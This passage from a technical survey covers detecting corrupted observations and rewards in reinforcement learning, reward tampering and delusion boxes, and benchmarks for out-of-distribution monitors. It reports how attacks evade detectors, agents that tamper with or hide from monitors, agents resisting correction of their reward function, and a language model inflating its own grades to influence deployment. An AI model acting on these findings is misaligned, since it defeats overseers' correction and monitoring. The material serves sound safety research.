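Rani and Franceschetti call this the information-advantage condition. With γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 0.1, Φ_min has to exceed 0.38. In the docking example, an error of one percentage point in the attacker's estimate shifts the average by 0.09, so the condition holds only if the estimate is off by more than about 4 points. After watching 90 docking attempts, an attacker's typical error would be about that size. The agent could restore its advantage by training longer to reduce ε̄.

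The condition is strict because it must hold whichever actions the agent takes. If one action always has the same result, an attacker who has seen that result once can forge it perfectly, which makes Φ_min zero. The algorithm might still catch the attacker's mistakes about other actions, because it raises an alarm for the largest deviation.

An attacker can replace one state with another of equal value without changing the Bellman deviation, even if the two states require different actions. In CartPole, for example, a state and its mirror image have equal value because a pole leaning left is as easy to save as one leaning right. A perfect illusory attack also follows the true physics after the replacement, so Φ_min is zero and the guarantee does not apply. The two proofs are consistent because Rani and Franceschetti's method relies on errors in the attacker's model, while Franzmeyer and colleagues'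 perfect attack requires a model without any.

Randomness in the environment helps the attacker by making many false histories plausible, but the attacker then needs more data to get their frequencies right. In a predictable environment, the attacker can learn each result from a single example, but few false histories are plausible.

The agent's and the attacker's errors both shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so an attacker who eavesdrops for twice as long forces the agent to train for about twice as long. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the required training time is proportional to the eavesdropping time multiplied by (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. That factor is about 9 when γ is 0.4 and 3,600 when γ is 0.9, so by this formula the agent with the higher γ, which gives more weight to distant rewards, needs about 400 times as much training to keep its advantage. The real ratio may be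 smaller, because the formula leaves out the tendency of state values to rise with γ, which makes the attacker's mistakes more visible.

Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a simulated random walk with 11 positions, where the agent earns the most reward by staying near the centre. They used a γ of 0.4, a fairly easy case by their formula. The agent trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker eavesdropped for 1,000. The largest average deviation settled above the threshold during an attack and stayed below it without one. They then ran 1,000 trials for each of many combinations of training and eavesdropping times. The boundary between likely and unlikely detection was close to a straight line, as expected from the proof. They have not yet extended the method to continuous states or to the large neural networks that most practical agents use.

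An agent also cannot check whether it has the advantage, because Φ_min depends on what the attacker knows. It can estimate only ε̄, which lets it limit false alarms but not missed detections.

### How long detection takes

The guarantee applies as the number of observations grows without limit, and it doesn't ensure that the alarm comes before the first harmful action. In the docking example, a single deviation has a standard deviation of 3.6, while the threshold is 0.19. The robot would need about 3,900 attempts before chance alone had less than a 1-in-1,000 probability of pushing the average past the threshold. At one attempt a day, that would take more than ten years.

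Much of this delay comes from the method. By the earlier delay formula, an ideal test given both success rates could distinguish 70% from 80% in about 330 attempts, with one false alarm allowed per 10,000. Even that would be too slow if a single failure were dangerous. Under the perfect attack in CartPole, the pole fell after about 30 steps.

An attacker can slow detection further by attacking only some of the time. If the attack is active a fraction ν of the time, the condition becomes νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄. With ν = 0.1, Φ_min has to exceed 3.8 instead of 0.38.

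Starting the attack late also delays the alarm, because the algorithm averages over the agent's whole history. If the docking attack began after 4,000 clean attempts, the average would pass the threshold only after about 1,070 forged ones. Rani and Franceschetti prove that a late start does not change the eventual result, but the attacker may need only a few forged attempts to do harm. A CUSUM test of the deviations would probably react faster, because a long normal period would not offset later evidence.

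### When training is also corrupted

Both proofs assume that the agent learned from accurate observations. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) instead examine attacks made during training. Earlier attacks often changed the agent's view of the world in a fixed way, so an agent that knew the method could reverse the change. Lu and colleagues' attacker changes it at random.

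In their example, an attacker sends drones to find out whether a defender has strong air defences, which the attacker believes is 50% likely. The defender tosses a coin. On heads it uses air defences against every drone, borrowing them if necessary, and on tails it uses none. Whatever the drones encounter, the attacker's estimate stays at 50%. Knowing about the coin doesn't help the attacker, because it doesn't know how the coin landed.

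Lu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the harm from such an attack. The agent's average loss is at least the smallest loss from using a wrong policy, multiplied by the probability that the agent's best guess about the world is wrong. In the drone example that probability is one-half, so if a wrong policy loses at least 10 units of reward, the average loss is at least 5. No method of analysing the training data can bring the average loss below this limit. However, the attacker must have the means to carry out the deception, and a side with no air defences may not be able to borrow any.

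An easier method is to swap the labels of the states. With five states there are 120 possible arrangements, and the attacker picks one at random and applies it to every observation during training. The agent would then learn a Q-function that fits the relabelled states, so its Bellman deviations would stay small while the deception continued. If the attacker stopped, the accurate observations could cause large deviations and set off the monitor's alarm.

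Lu and colleagues' limit applies to a policy that the agent chooses from its corrupted training data and then keeps. An agent that continued to learn from accurate observations might correct its mistakes, but its actions would have real consequences while it learned.

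## Proofs about corrupted reward

A reward can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers a shower where its reward sensor short-circuits and gives the highest possible reading. They prove that the robot cannot tell from its rewards alone that this reading is false, unless it can assume something about how corruption works. It can find out with the right extra information, such as reports about the shower received in other rooms. Even then, a robot designed to maximize its observed reward would have no reason to leave the shower.

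### True and observed reward

Reinforcement-learning theory usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state:

observed reward in state s = C_s(true reward in state s)

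All rewards lie between 0 and 1. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the reward unchanged where the sensor works. The agent always knows which state it is in, but it sees only the observed reward and does not know C. The definition also covers the earlier example of the vacuum cleaner that ejects its dust to collect it again, even though its sensor works.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy for the agent's world would. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds the agent might be in.

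### Every world has a twin

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 for each. At least two worlds fit these observations.

| Place | Observed reward in both worlds | True reward in world A | True reward in its twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A the shower's reward is corrupt, and in the twin the kitchen's is. The robot sees the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends 80% of its time in the kitchen, it loses 0.2 per step in world A and 0.8 in the twin. Splitting its time equally minimizes its worst-case loss, at 0.5 per step in either world.

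The general proof pairs every world with a twin in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards stay the same:

1. If a policy collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the twin.
2. Let M be the most that any policy could collect in the original world and m the least. The most that any policy could collect in the twin is then t − m.
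3. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the twin.
4. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more.

M − m is the largest regret any policy could have in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is greatest shows that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem. More training does not help, because it only gives the agent more of the same observations.

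The theorem assumes that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, which is unrealistic. A real sensor is unlikely to invert the reward in every room, and an engineer who knows that water damages electronics would suspect the shower before the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues do not find their result surprising, and use it to argue that designers should state exactly how observed reward relates to true reward. But ruling out strange kinds of corruption isn't enough, because in the example above each world has only one corrupt reward and the robot still can't tell which one it is. The engineer can tell only by using knowledge that did not come from the reward signal.

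### When only a few rewards are wrong

Everitt and colleagues show that two kinds of agent can have almost the worst possible regret even when designers know that at most q states are corrupt, if q is at least 2. One kind maximizes its observed reward. The other is a Bayesian agent that treats observed reward as evidence and maximizes expected true reward. The result holds even in an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high true rewards.

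Suppose there are ten rooms with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two of these are wrong. After visiting every room, the Bayesian agent settles in the one where it expects the most true reward, say the room showing 0.9. In one possible world, this room is really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 is really worth 1. Only two rewards are wrong and the observations are unchanged, so the agent stays there and loses 0.9 at every step. A similar world exists whichever room the agent prefers. With n rooms, the loss per step is 1 − 1/n.

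This result covers only the worst case, and one could object that a Bayesian agent with accurate initial beliefs would do well on average. Everitt and colleagues reply that agents often prefer corrupt states, which would be very unlikely if corruption struck at random. Searching for the highest reading tends to lead an agent to the faulty sensor.

An agent can do better if it knows that similar states have similar true rewards. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, on a scale that the designer chooses. They give an algorithm that finds corrupt states from the observed rewards:

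1. It counts how many other states break this rule when paired with each state.
2. Starting with the state that has the most violations, it marks states as corrupt and ignores them in later counts.
3. It stops when the next state has no violations left.

In one example, true rewards on a five-by-five grid change by at most 1 between neighbouring squares. A corrupt corner violates this limit because it shows 11 beside squares showing 7 and 6. The algorithm provably finds every corrupt state if at least one state is clean and each corrupt state has more violations with clean states than any clean state has in total.

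These conditions suit a fault confined to one spot, such as a short circuit, better than one that spreads gradually over neighbouring states. They also exclude tasks with a single isolated reward, because a sharp rise in the true reward would violate them. In the grid tests, an agent using the algorithm learned the best policy but needed about twice as many episodes as an agent that saw the true rewards.

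### Asking about one place from another

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent can observe a state's reward only while in that state, so a robot that gets a false reading in the shower has no other reading to check it against. Even if the sensor is guaranteed to work in the laboratory, the robot can't infer that it works in the shower. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can observe the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

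The table shows what a robot might observe in a house where only the shower corrupts its observations.

| Where the robot is | Reward reported for shower | Reward reported for kitchen | Reward reported for hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without decoupled feedback, the robot would see each location's reward only while in that location, and those rewards are 1, 1 and 0.5. With decoupled feedback, two of the three reports about the shower are 0. If the robot knows that at most one location is corrupt, it can conclude that the shower is worth 0.

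Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward in a finite expected time under these conditions:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
- The designers have identified a set of safe states, possibly empty, where every observation is accurate.
- At most q of the remaining states are corrupt.
- The agent can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2q states.

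With more than 2q observers, the corrupt ones are always a minority, as in the majority vote among physical sensors. The Bayesian agent that failed in the ten rooms then succeeds, and its average regret falls to zero over time.

The time required may be long. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and it bounds the expected time at 4D·A^(2D)·S³ steps, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route. For three rooms with three actions and D = 1, the bound is 972 steps. A sensible agent should be much faster, but it may still have to enter the corrupt state before learning to avoid it. The first condition rules out states that the agent cannot leave, so the proof does not cover a robot that the shower would destroy.

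The conditions also assume that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it asks about. A human evaluator who wrongly believes that robots belong in showers would violate this assumption, because the robot would get the same wrong answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues consider careful human evaluations in a safe laboratory a realistic way to meet the conditions. Watching what people do is less reliable, because a person's actions mostly reveal the value of states close to the current one.

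Voting also fails if the agent can corrupt its feedback everywhere, for example by pressing a button that adds 10 to every score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) offers a method that does not need to detect this corruption. At each step, the agent chooses one action to take and, independently, another to ask a supervisor about. It learns only from the supervisor's score for the action it asked about.

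Suppose the supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for pressing the button, and pressing the button adds 10 to the reward the agent receives. In ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing the button earns 0 + 10 = 10, so the agent learns to press it. Now suppose the agent asks about one action while taking another, and presses the button half the time. Questions about working score 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and questions about pressing the button score 0 + 5 = 5. The agent learns to work, because the corruption raises both averages equally.

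This proof requires that approval is accurate and that corruption adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues concede that this requirement is too strong for many real settings. The proof would not hold for an action that raised only the scores of questions about itself.

### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of reward information can still limit the damage through quantilization, which means choosing at random among options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there.

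"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a limit on the average loss of an agent that picks a state at random from those whose observed reward meets a threshold, then stays there. The proof assumes that at most q of the S states are corrupt, that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that high true rewards are common. The last assumption means that, for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The best threshold is 1 − √(q/S), and the average loss per step is then at most 1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

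| Share of states that are corrupt | Threshold | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

With 1,000 states and one corrupt, about 32 states pass the threshold, so the agent has roughly a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one. If it does, it stays there permanently, which matters if the corrupt state is dangerous as well as worthless.

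The assumption that good states are common matters. Everitt and colleagues tested agents on a grid of 25 squares with one corrupt square. With four good squares, quantilizing agents averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, compared with 0.01 for a standard learning agent. With only one good square, they averaged 0.05 to 0.38.

An earlier version of quantilization, by Jessica Taylor, chooses among actions that people have demonstrated. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates its guarantee. An agent that picks from the top tenth of demonstrated actions takes any one action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did. So if the measured reward leaves out some harm, the agent's expected hidden harm is at most ten times theirs. Carey shows that this guarantee fails if the unmeasured effects can also be very beneficial. The demonstrators'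 benefits and harms might then cancel out on average, while the agent selects more of the harmful actions than the beneficial ones.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the further question of where a trusted set of actions would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on how strongly a system optimizes to be worthwhile, because they reduce performance on everything the system does.

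### Why an agent might keep a false reward

An agent that maximizes observed reward has no motive to act on corruption, even if it can detect it. If it learned for certain that the shower's reward was false, it would still gain nothing by leaving, because the sensor would read 1 there and no other room could offer more.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives a short proof. Suppose one action always produces the maximum observed reward of 1 and is available in every state, while honest work produces at most r < 1. Always taking that action gives the highest possible total observed reward, and each step of honest work reduces that total by at least 1 − r. The proof holds whether or not the agent knows that the reward is false.

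In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau analyse a more general temptation, the delusion box, which is their term for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They compare four idealized agents, which seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions and knowledge respectively.

The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.6, the agent uses the box when it is more than about 71% sure the box exists.

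The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box, to show themselves a completed goal or an easily predicted sequence. This replaces their view of the world, whereas the reward-seeking agent can replace just its reward and keep the rest of its observations accurate, so it may still know exactly what is happening outside. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some conditions, the reward-seeking agent would behave like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program, since losing that program is the main threat to its reward. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids relying on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

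A designer might add a monitor to detect tampering and penalize the agent for it. Uesato and colleagues point out that this would work if the monitor caught every case, but otherwise the agent gains by finding ways to tamper that the monitor misses.

### Judging the future by present standards

In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for designs that remove an agent's motive to tamper. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause something if it can cause it and doing so would increase its observed reward. To check for such goals, they draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. If no path of arrows leads from the agent's action through the reward function to its reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to alter the function. If there is such a path, the agent might have that goal.

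One of their designs changes which reward function the agent uses to judge the future. Let R(S_t; Θ_t) be the reward for the state at time t, according to the reward function in force at that time. At the present time k, the two kinds of agent maximize different sums over future times:

- An ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t).
- A current-reward agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k).

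The current-reward agent judges results by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by installing a more generous one. But it may have a reason to stop people from correcting its reward function, since the corrected agent would pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues remove this reason by having the agent plan as if its reward function would never change.

The designs are compared in a small simulated world where the reward function wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. A user corrects the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares.

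| Agent | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Current-reward, expects its function to change | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current-reward, plans as if its function will not change | Does not avoid the user, is corrected and collects diamonds |

The result for the last agent requires that the reward function depend only on the state of the world and affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate.

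This design would not get the robot out of the shower, because the robot's reward function is intact but receives a false input. The current function therefore also gives the shower the maximum reward. To handle false inputs, the 2019 paper uses Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. In the diamond example, the robot sees the real diamonds before it tapes any pictures to its lens. It can remember where they are, so the pictures need not change its beliefs or increase its reward. For the proposal to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

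*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that such an agent needs an accurate model of its environment, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious failures, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

Belief-based reward gives the robot an incentive to find out whether the shower's reading is false, but does not give it a way to do so. If it has asked about the shower in enough other rooms, it will leave, but if its only evidence is the reading itself, it may believe the shower is the best place to be.

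An agent may also have reasons to corrupt feedback that doesn't affect its reward. Africa and Ting warn that a language model that understands its situation might inflate its own grades to influence whether people deploy it.

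## Benchmarks for detecting unfamiliar inputs

An agent with a camera often has no second sensor to check each image against and no equations to predict the next one. It can instead check whether an image resembles those used to train its neural network. Researchers have proposed dozens of scores for this. The scores work well on images that clearly differ from the training images, but often miss unfamiliar images that look similar to them. They also measure unfamiliarity, which is only loosely related to corruption.

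### Four ways to score an image

An image classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. To get class probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit z and divides each result by their sum. The main scores are:

- **Maximum class probability:** the largest value of e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j). A low value suggests an unfamiliar image.
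- **Energy:** −log Σ e^(z_j). A high value suggests an unfamiliar image. Adding 5 to every logit changes the energy but leaves the class probabilities the same.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** the smallest value, over all classes c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀV⁻¹(h − μ_c). Here h contains the image's features, μ_c is their average for class c, and V is their covariance within a class. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar image.
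- **Likelihood:** p(x), the probability density that a generative model gives to the image x after training on familiar images. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image.

The first three can all fail on an image that looks nothing like the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane shown to a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. Suppose the network has one feature for long snouts, which it uses as the logit for "dog", and one for pointed ears, which it uses as the logit for "cat". Typical dogs have a snout value of 8 and an ear value of 2, typical cats have the reverse, and each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. The aeroplane's nose activates the snout feature.

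| Image | Snout, ears | Probability of "dog" | Energy | Distance from nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 8, 2 | 99.8% | −8.0 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | 7, 1 | 99.8% | −7.0 | 0.5 |
| Dog with its face half hidden | 3, 2 | 73% | −3.3 | 6.3 |

The half-hidden dog is more unfamiliar than the aeroplane on all three scores. The network has no feature for wings, because wings never helped it tell cats from dogs.

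### Near and far cases

Researchers usually test these scores with OpenOOD, a collection of benchmarks that separates near cases, which resemble the training images, from far cases, which clearly differ. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compared eight detectors on two networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were a vision transformer and ResNet-50, an older design. The table gives each AUROC from the worst detector to the best.

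| Unfamiliar images | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard: new classes close to ImageNet's (near) | 0.59–0.73 | 0.47–0.73 |
| NINCO: other new objects (near) | 0.66–0.87 | 0.61–0.82 |
| iNaturalist: wild species (far) | 0.79–0.97 | 0.63–0.93 |
| Textures (far) | 0.81–0.95 | 0.86–0.98 |
| Handwritten digits (far) | 0.53–0.99 | 0.90–1.00 |

The best detector for the transformer missed 12% of the iNaturalist images but 84% of the SSB-Hard ones when it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. At ten familiar images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

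A detector that works on one network may fail on another. Energy had an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting handwritten digits on ResNet-50 but only 0.53 on the transformer, even though digits look nothing like photographs. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) reports similar reversals in tests of 15 existing detectors on four networks. SCALE, which rescales a network's internal activity, was the best on ResNet-50, with an average of 0.89, but fell to 0.67 on a vision transformer. None of these figures covers inputs deliberately designed to evade detection.

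A monitor can also alter an image to reduce the network's confidence, which tends to fall further when the image is unfamiliar. The method in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) makes a few small changes to each image, each in the direction that reduces confidence, and keeps the lowest score. On a ten-class network trained to resist such changes, it raised the AUROC of one probability-based score from 0.89 to 0.92 for unfamiliar images similar to the training images. The gain was smaller in Gursoy and Mansard's ImageNet tests, where the method averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain maximum probability.

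### Blur, noise and bad weather

A faulty sensor can make an image of ordinary objects unfamiliar. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on photographs of everyday scenes with blur, noise and other damage added at five levels of severity. The monitors ran alongside object detectors, networks that find and label objects in an image.

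| Monitor | AUROC, mildest damage | AUROC, worst damage |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector's own confidence | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Likelihood (best at worst damage) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| General scores based on features | 0.63–0.66 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Monitor built to detect damage | 0.84–0.89 | 0.96–0.97 |

Confidence is a poor guide partly because a badly damaged image may produce no detections, which is also the correct result for an empty scene.

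Becker and colleagues built their own monitor by training a small network to give similar features to pairs of different photographs damaged in the same way. The network therefore learned to respond to the damage and ignore the content. The monitor scores an image by the distance between its features and the average features of clean images.

The monitor's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 on photographs of real snow, fog and rain. Adding artificial weather to the training raised the range to 0.72–0.97, so the monitor works better when its designers anticipate the kind of damage. The monitor does not directly predict an object detector's mistakes, because the detector may still work on a damaged image or fail on a clean one.

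A network trained to recognize objects in blurred images learns to ignore blur, which makes blur harder for a monitor to detect. Karmacharya and colleagues found that damaged images differed clearly from clean images in their transformer's early layers but largely overlapped with them in the last layer, which most standard detection scores use.

### Whether the alarm comes before the failure

A robot needs the alarm early enough to act on it. *Physical AI* points out that lead time, the interval between an alarm and a failure, is meaningful only if someone has identified when both occurred. Some evaluations measure timing more loosely. *ReAP* (2026), for example, reports how far through a failed run the first alarm came. An alarm halfway through scores 0.5 whether the robot was about to drop an object or had already dropped it.

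Some published results may also depend heavily on elapsed time. Many simulations stop when the robot succeeds but continue to a time limit when it fails. A detector that uses only elapsed time can therefore identify failures by raising an alarm once a run has lasted longer than most successful ones.

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared a clock, which predicts failure from elapsed time alone, with FIPER, a published robot monitor. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raised no alarm. On a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.97 and FIPER scored 0.71. They then considered only runs still in progress at a quarter of the time limit, so that elapsed time was the same for all. FIPER scored 0.53 on this task, close to chance, and between 0.55 and 0.67 on three others.

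To confirm the cause, the researchers recorded 816 new runs with a different robot control program. The clock scored 0.5 when every run had the same length and 0.97 when successful runs ended early. A measure that gives more credit for early alarms was less vulnerable, and the clock never significantly beat FIPER on it. In another 1,248 runs, adding camera images to a monitor that already had data on the robot's state and actions raised its AUROC by only 0.0035.

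*EgoOddball* does not show that any of the monitors gives useful warning before a failure begins. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents a monitor, Sentinel, that is meant to detect failures as they occur, and does not claim that it gives such warning.

*CUSP* (Kang and Seo, 2026) measured warning time on a wheeled off-road robot. A person took control before each accident, so the recordings contained no failures. Three reviewers watched each approach to a hazard and marked the first moment at which continuing would lead into it. The monitor learned to predict this moment from the camera image, the robot's speed and the curve of its path, and added up evidence over time with a CUSUM test.

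Kang and Seo tested the monitor at five new sites with a target of ten false alarms an hour. In 85 of 142 cases, it raised an alarm after the marked moment but before the person took control. In 64 cases, the alarm came more than 2 seconds before the takeover. Road engineers commonly allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard, so some of these warnings might be too late for a person but early enough for an automatic stop.

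Monitors that flagged unfamiliar terrain did much worse than the new monitor. One based on Mahalanobis distance detected 24 hazards, 20 of them at a site where bushes and tree trunks filled the view. At the other four sites, where many hazards were slopes that looked drivable, it detected 4 of 92 hazards, while the new monitor detected 45.

The new monitor had the advantage of training on 163 marked hazards. At three sites it also received the path that a human driver later took, which would not be available in real time. At the two sites where the robot drove itself, the new monitor detected 44 of 61 hazards and the best alternative detected 20.

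### What the scores measure

In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues argue that most of these scores do not establish what matters, which is whether an image came from a different source. Probability-based scores measure a network's uncertainty about which of its known labels applies, while distance-based scores measure whether an image's features are unusual.

Li and colleagues found that ImageNet networks can be uncertain about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many familiar photographs contain several objects, so a network may reasonably divide its probability among several labels. Probability-based scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, the networks were as certain as on familiar images, and the scores did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, the scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar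 images on average while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones.

Distance-based detection failed when a network had not learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 0.54, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

They also estimated how much a better distance score could help. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real monitor could not do, and the classifier still could not completely separate the two on the hardest sets. Using only the most informative features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 0.1 on average. But the best features for detecting one set of unfamiliar images were worse for others, so a designer cannot choose them without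 knowing in advance what will go wrong.

Several popular remedies left the problem in place:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| A very large network trained on internet-scale data | Overlapping features still caused more than 5% error in a near case |
| Training the network to be unsure about a set of outliers | Detection improved for most new classes but not for handwritten digits, and accuracy on harmlessly altered images fell by over 10% |
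| Adding an "unseen" class, with cups and skyscrapers as examples | The network detected bottles and cans but not hamsters |
| Measuring uncertainty about the network's own parameters | Detection got worse as the amount of familiar training data grew |

Likelihood has a different weakness, because it ignores how probable a reading is under the unfamiliar source. Suppose familiar readings are normally distributed around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings gives 2 and −2 the same likelihood. Yet 2 is about 7 times as probable under the unfamiliar source, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar one. Likelihood under this model has an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.92 for treating higher readings as more suspicious. The second method requires the designer to know that unfamiliar readings tend to be higher.

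These results rule out a general guarantee, but the scores can still be useful when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones, as many far cases do. The limit found with the simple classifier applies only to the last layer's features. Karmacharya and colleagues' results suggest that earlier layers may contain more information. A more flexible classifier might also extract more from the last layer.

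### When detection is learnable

A monitor that trains only on familiar data has to cope with unfamiliar sources it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, count detection as learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best detector available to it, given enough familiar examples. It must do so for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources that the designer considers possible. They prove that:

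- Detection is not learnable if every pair of sources is possible, because the two may overlap.
- Ruling out overlap is not always enough. For detectors based on fully connected neural networks, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
- If there are finitely many possible familiar sources, detection is learnable exactly when each has a single detector that is close to the best against every unfamiliar source that might accompany it.

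Suppose a thermometer's good readings lie between 15 and 25 degrees. If faulty readings can fall in the same range, the best rule for detecting faults depends on where the faulty readings cluster, and good readings provide no information about that.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability from uniform to non-uniform. Uniform learnability requires a fixed number of examples to be enough for every permitted pair of sources. If learnability is non-uniform, the algorithm still eventually has enough examples, but nobody can limit the number in advance.

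| Assumption about the sources | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known size | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and one source's density has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and the familiar region has no holes or dents | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
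| The same, and familiar inputs also have a probability density | Yes | No |

If faulty inputs are always more than a known distance from good ones, the algorithm can accept any input within that distance of a familiar example. Suppose a thermometer's good readings range from 15 to 25 degrees, and its faulty readings are always more than 2 degrees from any good one. The monitor can divide the range into five 2-degree intervals, and one good reading in each is enough for it to accept the whole range and no faulty readings. With ten such thermometers, there are nearly 10 million combinations of intervals, and the monitor could need an example of each. It might need far fewer if most combinations never occur. Good readings alone cannot prove that faulty readings are always that far away.

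### Harmless novelty and familiar-looking errors

A monitor based on unfamiliarity raises alarms for many inputs that pose no problem for an agent. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a test in which detectors should flag only new kinds of object and treat unusual pictures of known objects, such as sketches, as familiar. On this test, fourteen existing scores had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.69, and the best version of the paper's method reached 0.80. Irrelevant details can also affect a score. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026), a study of 40 methods, found that changing an artefact's colour could make it harder to detect, especially for feature-based methods.

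Corruption that looks familiar causes the opposite error, a missed detection. If a camera freezes on a clean image of an empty corridor, a score computed from one image at a time stays the same after someone walks into the corridor. The replayed plant readings in the section on process control escaped detection for a similar reason. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that grasps the wrong cup may trigger no alarm because every part of the robot is working normally.

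False observations of success can look just as ordinary. A "task complete" message has the same wording whether or not the task is complete, so a score based on the message alone is the same in both cases. To detect a false message, the agent would have to check the result of the task.

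## Experiments with attackers who know the detector

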